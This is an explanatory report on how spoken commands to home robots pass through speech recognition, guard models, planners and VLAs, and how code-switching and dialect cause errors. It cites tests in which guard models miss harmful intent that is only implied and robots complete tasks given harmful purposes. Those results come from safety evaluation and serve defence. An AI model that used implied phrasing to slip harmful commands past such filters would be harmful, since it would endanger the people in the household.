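# Safety filtering of spoken commands to home robots in multilingual households

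## What happens between a spoken command and a robot's movement?

Home robots do household chores such as tidying, fetching and cleaning, and the newer ones take spoken commands. A robot that can lift a pan can also spill its contents on someone, so its maker needs a way to stop a dangerous command before the robot acts on it. A safety filter is any component that can allow or block a command or a plan. Developers have built and tested most of these filters on standard English text, but people in many households mix two languages in one sentence (code-switching) or speak a regional dialect. In some families, the grandparents are most comfortable in one language and the children in another.

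In a constructed example, a Spanish-English family owns a robot that can cook simple meals. The grandmother sees a dishcloth on a burner just as the robot comes to start dinner, and calls out, "No prendas la stove" (do not turn on the stove). Her sentence is Spanish except for the word "stove," and everyone else in the kitchen understands it at once.

Between her voice and the robot's arm there are usually six stages. Products differ, and some designs merge several stages into one, but the common order runs like this:

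| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone and wake-word detector | All the sound in the room | A clip of speech that seems meant for the robot |
| Speech recogniser | The clip | A written transcript |
| Guard model | The transcript | A label, safe or unsafe |
| Planner | The request, often with a camera image | A list of steps |
| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | One step and the camera images | Movements for the arms and hands |
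| Controller | Those movements | Motor signals, within limits on speed and force |

### From sound to text

A wake-word detector is a small program that runs all the time and waits for a name or set phrase. The robot starts recording a command only after the program detects one. Some makers want a less rigid trigger. In *NEO Home Robot*, the launch statement for 1X's humanoid home robot, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise that NEO can recognise when someone is addressing it. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists four beamforming microphones, which favour sound from one direction.

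This stage can miss a speaker or pick up the television. It can also start recording a fraction of a second late, which in the example is enough to lose the word "No". The remaining words, "prendas la stove", are close to an order to turn the stove on. The task is harder when several people talk at once. In *Audio-Visual Rearrangement* (2026), a simulated household agent must find an object that someone has asked for aloud and carry it to that person, with other people in the room. Interfering sound remained one of the main unsolved difficulties.

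The clip then goes to the speech recogniser, a model that turns audio into text. The text loses most of the tone, urgency and direction of the voice. The recogniser can also drop a word, add one or replace one with a similar-sounding word. If its language is set to Spanish, it might write "stove" as "estuve" (I was), and the later stages would have no way to detect that anyone had mentioned a stove.

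### From text to a plan

A guard model is a language model that labels a text request as safe or unsafe before another model acts on it. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) lists three other places for a safety check: a planner or judge above the model that moves the robot, a filter on the movements that come out, and a monitor that reads the model's internal activations while it runs. A text guard checks only the words of a request, without any information about the objects around the robot.

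If the guard lets the request through, the planner, another language model, breaks it into steps. In *Instruct2Act* (2026), for example, Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, transcribes the instruction on the robot without an internet connection. One module then turns the text into named sub-actions such as reach, grasp, tilt, wipe and stir, each paired with an object, and a second module turns those into control commands.

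Planners can choose the wrong object, leave out a step or put the steps in the wrong order. The grandmother's sentence is also difficult because it forbids something, and a list of actions has no natural place for a prohibition. The planner can represent it only by omitting a step or by keeping a rule to apply later. If the robot already has a plan for dinner, the planner must go back and remove a step. "Prendas" is also the ordinary Spanish word for garments, so a planner that misreads the sentence could plan a laundry task instead.

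### From a plan to movement

The VLA takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements directly. A chat model can decline a request by writing a sentence, but the VLAs that Karne and Balaji studied "output only actions". Such a robot may fail to move, but that gives an observer no reason or warning. Any refusal or question back to the speaker has to come from a component around the VLA. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026), on a robot model from the Chinese speech company iFLYTEK, lists speech as a planned addition, partly so that a robot could ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

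Karne and Balaji tested whether the stated reason for a command affects whether a robot carries it out, using typed English instructions in a simulated kitchen. They took five ordinary tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting cream cheese in a bowl, and gave each one harmless and harmful reasons without changing the task itself. The harmful reasons, such as using the cream cheese to make a dog sick, ranged from hints to explicit statements. One vision-language-action (VLA) model, π0.5, completed the task in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95.4% to 96.6% with a harmful one, so the reason made almost no difference.

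The other, OpenVLA-OFT, failed all 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason, even when the task was harmless. It completed the bare task 19 times out of 20, but its fine-tuning had paired each task with a single fixed instruction, and an extra sentence was enough to make it fail. A robot tested on unfamiliar language may therefore do nothing dangerous only because it cannot follow the instruction.

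The controller comes last. It turns the movements into motor signals and caps speed and force. The robot's body also helps limit speed and force. 1X's product page lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second for NEO, a soft outer body, light tendon-driven joints and a Head Injury Criterion (a score that crash engineers compute from the acceleration of a struck head) below 250. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, including collision avoidance, yielding mechanisms and fault-tolerant control.

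These limits matter a good deal when a robot bumps into a child, but they do little to stop it from turning on the stove with the dishcloth still on the burner. Turning a knob takes hardly any force, and a robot can do it slowly enough to stay well within every limit.

### When one model takes the audio directly

According to *VLAS* (2025), the most common way to give a robot speech input is through an external recogniser. The alternative is to feed the sound straight into the model, as audio language models do, without a separate transcript. Some recent systems also generate the robot's movements this way. *VLAS* proposes a vision-language-action model (VLA) of this kind and reports that speech input helps with requests that depend on personal knowledge about the user.

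Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, compared the two designs on simulated tasks. Their system keeps the part of Whisper that encodes sound and drops the part that writes text. A small network compresses 1,500 frames of encoded speech into 32 units that π0.5 can process alongside the camera image. The first movement came after 109 milliseconds, compared with 324 for the version with a transcript. Writing the transcript took about 217 of those 324 milliseconds.

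The direct model was faster but less accurate. It completed 89.2% of one set of tasks and 86.0% of another, compared with 95.6% and 95.0% for the transcript version. With accents that were absent from training, the direct model completed about 85% of both sets. All the voices were synthetic, and the test covered accents but not mixed languages. The gap between the two versions may be smaller than it looks. Nan and colleagues label the transcript version a "text oracle", which suggests that π0.5 may have received the correct text rather than Whisper's transcript. One result is a little worrying, because a simpler variant of their own model fell from 69% to 38% success on one set of tasks when the accent was new, though its success on the other set hardly changed.

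For safety filtering, the bigger difference is that the direct design produces no text for a text guard to check. A designer can add a speech recogniser just for the guard, but the guard may then check a different version of the sentence from the one the robot acts on. The designer can instead move the check to a later step. *Cognitive Action Reasoning for Proactive Robots from Human-Centered Multimodal Observations* (2026) describes an intermediate design in which a model takes images and audio directly and names a high-level action, which fixed rules then match to one of the robot's ready-made skills. A filter could at least inspect the named action.

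### Misses, false refusals and wrong movements

A miss is an unsafe request that the filter passes as safe, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe requests that it misses. A false refusal is a harmless request that the filter blocks. Lowering the threshold for flagging a request reduces misses but adds false refusals, so judging a filter requires both figures.

Karne and Balaji found a steep trade-off between catching harmful commands and accepting harmless ones, even in English. They ran three guard models, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, on the same kitchen instructions. The guards flagged 92% to 98% of requests that stated a harmful purpose bluntly, but at most 6% of those that only implied it, although human annotators recognised the intent in 82% of the implied cases. No guard flagged a harmless instruction at these settings. Karne and Balaji then reset the thresholds using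 harmless robot instructions. With 1% to 3% false refusals, 50% to 90% of the implied-harm runs still ended with the task done and no flag raised. Getting that share below half for most guards meant flagging about one harmless instruction in ten. A family that gives its robot twenty harmless orders a day would have about two refused, and would probably want to turn the guard off.

Neither rate counts wrong movements, in which the robot turns a harmless command into a different and possibly dangerous action. If the recogniser drops the grandmother's "No", the guard receives an ordinary request to turn on the stove and labels it safe. If the transcript is correct but the planner drops the "No", the guard receives a request to leave the stove alone and labels that safe too. Both labels are correct, so even a text filter with no misses and no false refusals would let the robot light the burner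 under the dishcloth. The guard could block every mention of a stove, but that would also stop the robot from cooking.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that handle objects over many steps. It points out that an early mistake about what the instruction refers to can have no effect until the robot touches something much later. It also warns that making one layer safer does not by itself make the whole system safe.

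That warning matters for the evidence on multilingual homes, because nearly all of it comes from tests of single stages. No published study appears to have tested a mixed-language command all the way from the microphone to the motors. Researchers test recognisers on recordings, guards on typed prompts and VLAs on typed instructions in simulation, usually with different sentences and in different languages. Multiplying the results together would give a reliable figure for the whole system only if the errors at each stage were independent, and they probably are not. If six stages each handled 98 commands in 100 correctly, the product would be about 89 in 100, but the true figure could be worse or better. An English noun in a Spanish sentence may cause errors in both the recogniser and the planner, while a planner can sometimes repair a bad transcript from context.

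### What home robots can do in late 2026

In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) describe the humanoids meant for tidying homes as prototypes and the more versatile AI robots in general as "glitchy". They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still gets 100 of them wrong.

NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In the launch statement, Jang and colleagues say that from the first day it can open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights, and that owners can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely through chores it has not learned. In practice, NEO has relied on remote help more than this suggests. Fortune (2026) noted that it did none of the tasks autonomously in a Wall Street Journal reporter's trial. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра still described it as working under an operator in a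 virtual-reality headset, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) (roughly, "Humanoids have finally reached our flats, with one awkward catch"). heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for first deliveries to private customers.

Other companies also say openly that their robots depend on human operators. Tau Robotics sends humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour. Its chief executive told ABC News, in *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid on its own. A person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI. By December the service had reached Los Angeles, and Maxam (2026) reported in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home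 cleaning* that the operator decides when to steer the robot and when to let it work alone. Voxel, a small box-shaped robot that waters plants and sweeps up crumbs, also combines autonomy with remote control, as Eberhardt (2026) wrote in *Tuesday Labs debuts "droid butler" Voxel*.

A remote operator acts as another safety filter, and a fairly good one, since a person watching through the cameras might notice a dishcloth on a burner. The operator could also catch the grandmother's warning, but only if they can hear the kitchen and know enough Spanish to understand her.

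## How do people in multilingual households give instructions?

Bilingual speakers easily produce sentences like the grandmother's "No prendas la stove", which follow regular patterns even though they may sound like careless Spanish. Linguists have studied these patterns since the 1960s, mostly in recorded conversation between people. In a command to a robot, the patterns determine whether the word from the other language is the object, the action or the "not".

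### Where speakers switch

The best-known early rules for switching between languages come from Poplack (1980), *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*. Poplack analysed 66 hours of speech from 20 Puerto Rican residents of one block in East Harlem, some fluent in both Spanish and English and some much stronger in Spanish. She counted 1,835 switches and proposed two constraints on where they occur.

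Under the equivalence constraint, speakers tend to switch languages only where the word order of the two languages matches. A parent could say "Turn off the stove porque está caliente" (because it is hot), since both languages can put the reason after the command. "No lo touch" (don't touch it) would break the constraint, because Spanish puts the pronoun "lo" before the verb in a prohibition and English puts "it" after. The free morpheme constraint rules out a switch between a word and an ending that cannot stand alone. Poplack's example of an impossible word is "eat-iendo", an English verb with the Spanish equivalent of "-ing". She allowed an exception if the speaker pronounces the verb as a word of the other language.

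The speakers in her recordings almost always followed both rules. Fewer than 1% of the switches broke the equivalence constraint, mostly through adjective order, as in "pechos flat" (flat chests), and nobody produced a word like "eat-iendo". Speakers with weaker English also stayed grammatical, mainly by switching between sentences or adding tags such as "you know".

Other languages fit the constraints less well. In a Xhosa-English sentence about how children need to be treated, the speaker said "ba-treat-w-e", adding a Xhosa prefix for "they" and a Xhosa passive ending to the English verb. Poplack (2013), in *The second decade (1973–1983)*, replies that most counterexamples of this kind are single words that speakers have borrowed on the spot, and that borrowed words follow different rules. Her reply preserves the constraints but greatly narrows their scope, because she also reports that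 single words make up the vast majority of mixing. On her account, most mixed-language commands in a kitchen would fall outside the equivalence constraint.

Matching word order may not be enough to make a switch acceptable either. MacSwan (2005) cites a pair of sentences in which "The students habían visto" (had seen) is acceptable and "The student had visto" (seen) is not, although Spanish and English put these words in the same order. Such judgements need some caution, because one linguist thought it impossible to switch between an article and its noun, as in "the casa" (house), and another later found many such switches in recorded speech.

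### Which language supplies the grammar

Myers-Scotton (2005), in *Uniform structure*, restates a model she first published in 1993. In her model, the matrix language provides the grammatical frame of a mixed-language clause, and the embedded language contributes single words or whole phrases. Two principles identify the matrix language: it sets the order of words and word parts, and it supplies the markers whose form depends on something elsewhere in the clause, such as a verb ending that agrees with the subject.

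"No prendas la stove" has a Spanish frame by both tests. The ending of "prendas" agrees with the listener as subject, the negation follows Spanish order, and the only English word is the noun "stove". A filter that handled only the English would detect that the order concerns a stove, but not that the grandmother wants it left off. English can also supply the action, as in "ba-treat-w-e", where the grammar around it is Xhosa.

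The language that frames a clause can also change the word order of compound nouns. In recordings of 50 Xhosa-English bilinguals, "crime rate" became "i-rate y-e crime", roughly "the rate of crime". Speakers used the English compound order only when English framed the clause. A speaker might likewise call a gas stove "the stove of gas", giving the robot two familiar English nouns in an unfamiliar order.

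The main objection is that many mixed sentences have no clear matrix language. Gardner-Chloros and Edwards argue that a "base" language is often irrelevant or fails to explain what people say. *Rethinking the matrix language* adds that support for the model has come largely from pairs of languages that differ sharply in clause order or word endings. Vietnamese and English both put the verb before its object and use few endings, so neither principle identifies a matrix language in a command such as "Tắt the stove" (turn off the stove). Myers-Scotton herself limits the model to what she calls classic code-switching, and accepts that a composite kind, in which both languages shape the frame, may be more common.

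### Three ways of combining two languages

Muysken (2000), in *Bilingual Speech*, treats these rival rules as descriptions of different kinds of mixing. He names three, shown here with constructed household commands:

| Pattern | How the languages combine | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | A word or phrase from one language sits inside a sentence of the other | "Apaga la stove" (turn off the stove) |
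| Alternation | The speaker changes language partway through, grammar included | "Turn on the oven, pero no hasta que saque el plástico" (but not until I take out the plastic) |
| Congruent lexicalisation | Words from either language fill a grammar that both share | "Put de pan in de oven" (English "put", Dutch "de", and three words that exist in both) |

Alternation is probably the most dangerous of these for a robot. The first half of that command is a complete and sensible English order, but the condition that makes it safe is entirely in Spanish. A component that ignored the Spanish would have no sign that anything was missing.

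Critics can fairly object that the categories overlap. Muysken calls the differences gradual and says his criteria rarely settle a case on their own. He presents Poplack as the main exponent of alternation, yet he illustrates congruent lexicalisation with one of her sentences, "Why make Carol sentarse atrás pa'que everybody has to move" (the Spanish means "sit at the back so that").

Deuchar (2025), in *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, describes an attempt to quantify the typology. She and two colleagues, one of them Muysken, checked every switch in three sets of recordings against his list of features, adding a point to a pattern for each match and subtracting one for each mismatch. They classified Welsh-English speech as mainly insertion, with congruent lexicalisation second. They classified Taiwanese-Mandarin speech as congruent lexicalisation, and speech that mixed Mandarin with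 Tsou, another language of Taiwan, as both. So the labels describe a community's habits better than they describe a single sentence.

### Is "stove" a switch or a loanword?

A loanword is a word that speakers have taken into their own language, such as "algebra" in English. A switch is a brief move into the other language. It is hard to tell whether a single word is a loanword or a switch, and linguists still disagree about the distinction.

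In 1980 Poplack relied partly on pronunciation to decide whether a speaker had switched languages. "Leo un magazine" (I read a magazine) counted as a switch if the noun was pronounced as in English, and as plain Spanish if it was pronounced as in Spanish. By 2013 she had dropped this test because pronunciation varies too much, and she looked at grammar instead. Poplack and Meechan used grammar to classify French nouns in the speech of people who also spoke Wolof, a West African language. French adjectives usually follow the noun, but Wolof does not allow an adjective directly after a noun. All but one of the adjectives used with the French nouns came before the noun, and Poplack and Meechan concluded that the speakers had borrowed the nouns into Wolof.

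That evidence is less decisive than it looks because, if Wolof is the matrix language, Myers-Scotton's model also predicts Wolof word order around any inserted noun, whether or not it is a loan. Muysken points out that her model makes no essential distinction between mixing and borrowing at this level.

The dispute affects household speech because people insert nouns more often than anything else. Single nouns were the most common switch within sentences in Poplack's 1980 sample, with 175 cases, of which 141 were English nouns in Spanish. Muysken notes that the inserted word is often an everyday one, so forgetting the word in the other language does not explain the habit.

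Families are likely to use English names for appliances and medicines when speaking their home language, since they may have learned those names from a box, a shop assistant or a pharmacist. They may also use home-language names for dishes when speaking English. This is a reasonable guess rather than a measured result, partly because researchers often leave such words out of their counts. Poplack excluded most food names, along with English words that the community already used habitually. A family that has said "la stove" for thirty years might therefore add nothing to a count of switches, but a speech recogniser with a standard Spanish vocabulary would still lack the word "stove".

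### Who speaks which language to whom?

On the block Poplack studied, people mostly spoke Spanish at home, but no household setting was purely Spanish. Older residents, mostly born in Puerto Rico, spoke only Spanish or spoke it best. Younger people tended to be bilingual or stronger in English. In one of the study's two social groups, members generally spoke Spanish out of consideration for the older ones. A father might therefore give an order in Spanish while his mother is in the kitchen and mix Spanish and English after she leaves.

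Speakers also differed in how they mixed languages. Switches within a sentence made up 53% of all switches by bilinguals and 31% of those by people stronger in Spanish. The share was 59% among speakers who had learned English in early childhood and 30% among those who had learned it after the age of 13. The speaker's current age made no significant difference. These figures come from 20 people in the 1970s, so they are a rough guide at best. They suggest that a grandmother who learned English as an adult will mostly speak in Spanish sentences and add an English noun or tag, while her grandchildren will switch languages mid-sentence.

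How much people mix languages also depends on the listener. A fluent bilingual in Poplack's earlier research switched languages four times as often with fellow Puerto Ricans as with outsiders, and a much larger share of those switches fell within sentences. Partners who share both languages would be insiders in this sense. A paid carer from another background might hear the two languages kept apart, or a third language. It is unclear whether a family would speak to a robot as an insider or an outsider. If they treated it as an outsider in the first week and an insider by the third month, an early test would underestimate how much they mix languages.

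Many younger adults in multilingual households are heritage speakers, who grew up with one language at home and went to school in another. They often understand the home language better than they speak it. Generations can also differ in small points of grammar that matter when giving orders. *Shifting rules across generations* (Nguyen and Sim, 2026) studies when speakers in Canberra's Vietnamese community include or omit the subject of a sentence. If the subject is omitted, the listener has to work out from the situation who should act.

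Children in immigrant families often interpret for adults, and they may well relay adults' instructions to a robot too. A grandmother's "Don't light it until I've moved the cloth" could become "Grandma says wait". The robot would then hear the instruction in the child's voice, without learning why to wait or until when.

Speakers change their wording when a machine fails to understand them. They tend to repeat themselves more slowly and loudly, or shorten the command to a few words. Bilingual speakers can also try the other language. A grandmother who gets no response to "No prendas la stove" might switch to "Stove, no!", which is easier to hear but no longer contains a verb. The robot would have to guess whether she wanted the stove left off, turned off or left alone.

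Bilingual communities differ in how much they mix languages. Deuchar and her colleagues found that 9% of clauses contained both languages in Welsh-English conversation, compared with just under 12% in Spanish-English conversation in Miami and about 5% in Welsh-Spanish conversation in Patagonia. If people mixed at the same rate when giving orders, a family that gave twenty orders a day would mix languages in one or two of them. Seven Welsh-English bilingual children aged between 21 and 30 months already used Welsh as the grammatical frame for most of their mixed two-word utterances, as the adults around them did.

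### Dialect and diglossia

Speakers can depart from the standard form of a language without code-switching, or mixing in another language. Speakers of Caribbean Spanish often soften an "s" before certain consonants to a breath, so that "la estufa" (the stove) sounds like "la ehtufa". Basque tweets show similar differences in spelling, such as "dao" for the standard "dago" (is). These forms follow the ordinary grammar of a regional variety, and a system that treats them as mixed language or errors misclassifies them.

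The gap between formal and everyday speech is wider in societies with diglossia, where people use one variety of a language for formal purposes and another for daily life. Arabic is the usual example. Children learn a regional Arabic at home and Standard Arabic at school, and hardly anyone uses the standard to give orders in a kitchen. "Don't light the stove" is roughly "lā tushʿil al-mawqid" in Standard Arabic and "ma-twallaʿsh il-butagāz" in Egyptian. The verb and noun are different words, and the negation changes from a separate word before the verb to a pair of particles around it. A robot built only for Standard Arabic could miss the prohibition even when the speaker used no foreign word.

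Educated people have this problem too, because even a professor in Cairo speaks Egyptian Arabic at home. People can also mix the two varieties. In the 1960s the linguist John Gumperz studied Hemnesberget, a town in northern Norway where people spoke the local dialect in conversation and used Bokmål, a standard form of Norwegian, in church and at school. Deuchar recounts that students home for the holidays mixed the two within single sentences. Gumperz thought they did this to show that they belonged both to the town and to the educated world outside it.

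### Orders that do not sound like orders

People often make requests indirectly. "¿Me apagas la stove?" is literally a question ("do you turn off the stove for me?"), but in Spanish it is an ordinary way to ask someone to do it. "There's a dishcloth on the burner" is phrased as a statement, but in the grandmother's kitchen it would be an urgent warning. Family members understand these sentences because they can see the stove and know what usually happens next, while a text filter has only the words. In Karne and Balaji's tests, English guard models already missed most of the harm that speakers implied but didn't state, and an indirect request in two languages gives them even less usable information.

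In many languages, the verb form depends on how politely the speaker addresses the listener. In Spanish, "turn off" is "apaga" in familiar speech and "apague" in formal speech, and "don't turn on" is "no prendas" or "no prenda". A test that used only one form would leave out some speakers, since a grandmother and a visiting nurse may address a robot differently.

Kin terms can indicate who is meant to act. Vietnamese speakers use words such as "child" and "grandmother" where English has "I" and "you". In *Borrowing or Code-switching*, Nguyen (2018) found that 164 of the 196 single Vietnamese words that appeared in English speech in one set of conversations were kin terms. In one example, a speaker says "con worked it out somehow", where "con" (child) means "I". Nguyen set out to determine whether such words are switches or loans.

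The more pressing difficulty for a robot is that the meaning of "con" depends on who is speaking. When a grandmother says "Con turn off the stove" to her grandson, "con" means "you" and the sentence is an order. When he says the same words to her, "con" means "I" and he is saying that he will do it himself. Transcripts of the two sentences would be identical.

### What this means for test data

Developers rarely have recordings of real mixed-language commands, so they often generate examples. In *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) describe a common method that needs few resources, in which a program matches each word in a sentence to its translation and swaps some of them. They warn that naive swapping produces rigid phrasing and changes language at points where speakers could not, and they recommend limiting which words the program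 may swap.

A program could generate mixed versions of the grandmother's order by swapping words between "Don't turn on the stove" and "No prendas la estufa". Swapping the verb gives "Don't prendas the stove", which puts a verb with a Spanish agreement ending in an English frame. Myers-Scotton's model rules that out, and probably no one in the family would say it. Swapping the noun gives "Don't turn on the estufa", which is grammatical but may be less typical. In Deuchar's Miami data, unmixed clauses were more often in English, but Spanish supplied the frame for 63% of mixed clauses. In Wales, Welsh supplied it for 99%. A test set of English sentences with a foreign noun inserted would largely miss how these families mix languages.

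Newer methods use language models to write the mixed sentences, sometimes with instructions about where to switch languages. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a review of 327 studies, reports that human judges found only 60% to 65% of synthetic mixed text acceptable. It also cites work in which training on natural examples gave better results than training on synthetic ones. Artificial sentences are still useful for testing whether a filter fails on a particular noun, because a tester can change that noun and keep everything else fixed. Recorded conversation seldom allows this.

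Natural text can miss household speech as well. Heredia, Barnes and Soroa, in ACL's *Computational Approaches to Linguistic Code-Switching* (2025), built a Basque-Spanish collection from parliamentary transcripts and tweets. Software picked out 20,008 passages, and a manual check of a subset left 927 in a reliable core. To keep out loanwords, they accepted only passages with more than two words in each language and grammar from both, which they acknowledge removes some genuine code-switching. "No prendas la stove" would be excluded because it contains only one English word. The switch falls between sentences in nearly three-quarters of the core passages, so a filter has a complete sentence in each language.

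Testers also need a way to say how mixed a sentence is. A simple index is:

mixing index = 1 − (words in the main language ÷ words that belong to either language)

"No prendas la stove" has three Spanish words out of four, so its index is 1 − 3/4, or 25%. Small decisions can change the result. A tester who left out "no" because it is a word in both languages would get 1 − 2/3, or about 33%.

The index also doesn't account for grammar. Three of the four words in "Don't prendas the stove" are English, so it scores 25% as well. Counting language switches separates the two sentences slightly, since the grandmother's has one and the artificial one has two. But "Don't turn on the estufa" also has only one switch, so a tester would still need to ask bilingual speakers from the community which of these orders they would actually give.

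## Do speech recognisers hear mixed-language and dialect commands correctly?

The best recognisers now make few errors on mixed-language sentences when the speech is clear and both languages are widely used. They do much worse on real conversation, on languages with little training data, and when they are set to recognise only one language.

Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a recogniser hears "No prendas la stove" ("Don't turn on the stove") and writes "No prendas la estuve", one of the four words is wrong, so the rate is 25%. Dropping the "no" also gives 25%, so the rate doesn't distinguish a dangerous error from a harmless one. Several recent studies try to address this problem.

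### Why one language per recording is not enough

Whisper, the recogniser in some of the robot systems described earlier, processes audio in 30-second segments. For each segment, it outputs a single language label and then the transcript. A mixed-language sentence therefore gets one label, even if half of its words belong to another language.

In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (October 2026), Yanuka, Giryes and Alper measured how switching languages within a recording affects its transcript. In one test, bilingual speakers read sentences that switched once between English and another language. Whisper's word error rate was 16% when it transcribed the two parts separately and 26% when it transcribed the whole sentence. In another test, the researchers joined two recordings into a clip of about eight seconds. The error rate was 15% when both recordings were in the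 same language and 54% when they were in different languages.

Almost all the extra errors were in the part that was not in the language Whisper had selected. In the read sentences, Whisper usually translated that part into the selected language. In 218 of 286 joined clips, it left that part out entirely.

The cause seems to be the choice of language label more than the processing of the sound. Yanuka and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify the language from Whisper's internal activations. In the joined clips, the activations still matched the correct language at most moments, but Whisper had to give the whole clip one label. The researchers then shifted the activations for single-language recordings towards another language. Whisper switched to the new language in 28% of cases and wrote the transcript in it. When they supplied the correct label by hand, the transcript stayed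 in the original language and was nearly correct.

A proposed repair estimates the language again within a short window around each moment of speech. It removed 36% of a related error in one model and 58% in another, both of which write down speech sounds instead of words. These results don't show whether the repair would recover a whole missing phrase in Whisper.

For a robot, translation can be much less harmful than omission. If Whisper translates a mixed-language command as "No prendas la estufa" ("Don't turn on the stove"), the transcript doesn't match the speaker's words, but the instruction is still right. Leaving out a phrase can change the instruction, and the remaining text can still look normal.

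### What the language setting does

The owner of a device often chooses its language during set-up. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested how much that choice matters in eleven live transcription systems. They made 400 recordings by joining clips in two languages, and counted a language as lost if the system picked up less than 20% of its words.

With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and a copy of Whisper that the researchers ran themselves lost the other language in 86% to 99% of recordings. Selecting both languages cut this to between 33% and 46%. Three other systems, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, lost it in at most 20% of recordings. The same setting therefore filters out other languages in some products but has only a mild effect in others, and an owner could not easily tell which kind they had.

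These recordings resemble alternation, the pattern in the earlier order about the oven with plastic still inside. A system that discarded the Spanish half of that order would pass on only "Turn on the oven".

In some families, people mix languages less, but each person speaks a different one. For *MUSCAT*, Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded six conversations of this kind, in which one person spoke English and the other German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. When the language changed, recognisers often translated the new speaker's words into the previous speaker's language or left some of them out.

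Whisper's error rate on mixed-language conversations was 12% to 19%, depending on the microphone, when people cut the audio by hand into single-language pieces. With automatic cutting, it was 22% to 31%. The higher range is more realistic for a home robot, which has to cut the audio automatically. The recordings total only about an hour, though, and the conversations were about scientific papers.

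### How good are the best systems on clear speech?

In *CoSE-E*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test of mixed speech. They used a language model to write 1,212 requests of the kind office workers make to a computer helpdesk or personnel department. Each request combined English with Spanish, French, Canadian French, German or Mandarin. A speech synthesiser read the requests aloud, and trained linguists removed or sent back the ones that sounded unnatural.

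They then ran eight systems without telling them which language to expect, and scored the transcripts in three ways:

- Word error rate counts every difference from the original wording.
- Semantic word error rate counts only the differences that change the meaning.
- Answer error rate tests whether another program could still use the transcript. A language model writes three questions about each request, such as what the speaker is trying to connect to. Another model answers them twice, from the correct text and from the transcript. The rate is the share of questions for which the two answers differ.

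The results for Spanish-English were:

| System | Word error rate | Semantic word error rate | Answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.2% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.2% | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Voxtral Small | 4.9% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Parakeet v3 | 11.7% | 2.7% | 7.5% |
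| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 16.1% | 3.0% | 7.3% |

Qwen3-Omni and Nova-3 got the same share of words wrong, but Nova-3's errors changed the answer about three times as often. A developer comparing only their word error rates would miss this difference.

Gupta and colleagues isolated the effect of mixing languages by comparing each mixed request with the same request in a single language. Mixing significantly raised the word error rate in 63% of the comparisons, but the answer error rate in only 15%. These figures exclude Whisper, which tended to translate mixed requests into English instead of transcribing them. Part of the increase in errors may come from the set-up, since the systems received a language label for the single-language requests but not for the mixed ones.

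Most of the additional errors caused by mixing languages did no harm. The harmful ones were usually in a key term, such as a computer name or email address. When mixing introduced an error in a key term, the answer got worse about 40% of the time, compared with about 5% otherwise. In one request, every system transcribed two computer names correctly when the rest of the sentence was all English or all French, but got them wrong when the sentence mixed the two languages.

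Whisper had a word error rate of 61.5% on German-English requests but an answer error rate of only 9.2%, because an English translation usually still contains the answer. On Mandarin-English requests its answer error rate was 51.5%, so translation is not reliable for every language pair.

The index of how mixed a sentence is, described in the previous section, did not predict errors here. The number of language switches did, mainly in French-English, where each additional switch made an error more likely in six of seven systems. A test set with a high average index could therefore still be easy.

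Homes differ from this test in several ways. The audio was synthetic and had no background noise or hesitation, so Gupta and colleagues treat their results as a best case. One company, ElevenLabs, supplied both the voices and one of the leading recognisers. English was always the inserted language, and no request switched languages by starting a new clause. The requests were 12 to 40 words long, while a household command is often about four, which gives a recogniser much less context for working out an unclear word. The questions tested identifiers, technical terms and actions, so a high score does not show that a system reliably keeps the word "not".

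### What happens in real conversation

Recordings of real people give much higher error rates. Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate WER*, tested six systems on seven online Spanish lessons, in which English-speaking learners and their teachers moved between the two languages. The table shows word error rates for three of the systems:

| System | Spanish only | Mixed | English only |
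|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Voice Transcribe | 14.1% | 20.4% | 22.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Zoom captions | 32.3% | 47.2% | 54.6% |

The English results are surprising, since English is usually the easiest language for a recogniser. English-only turns were rare in these lessons and averaged about four words. A short English remark in a mostly Spanish conversation may be hard to recognise because so little English surrounds it. If so, a short command in a household's less common language could be hard to recognise too.

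Learners were also harder to transcribe than teachers. Muse's error rate was 12.8% for teachers and 22.9% for learners, and Whisper's was 28.2% and 50.9%. Error rates for relatives or carers who are still learning the family's language would probably be closer to the learners' rates.

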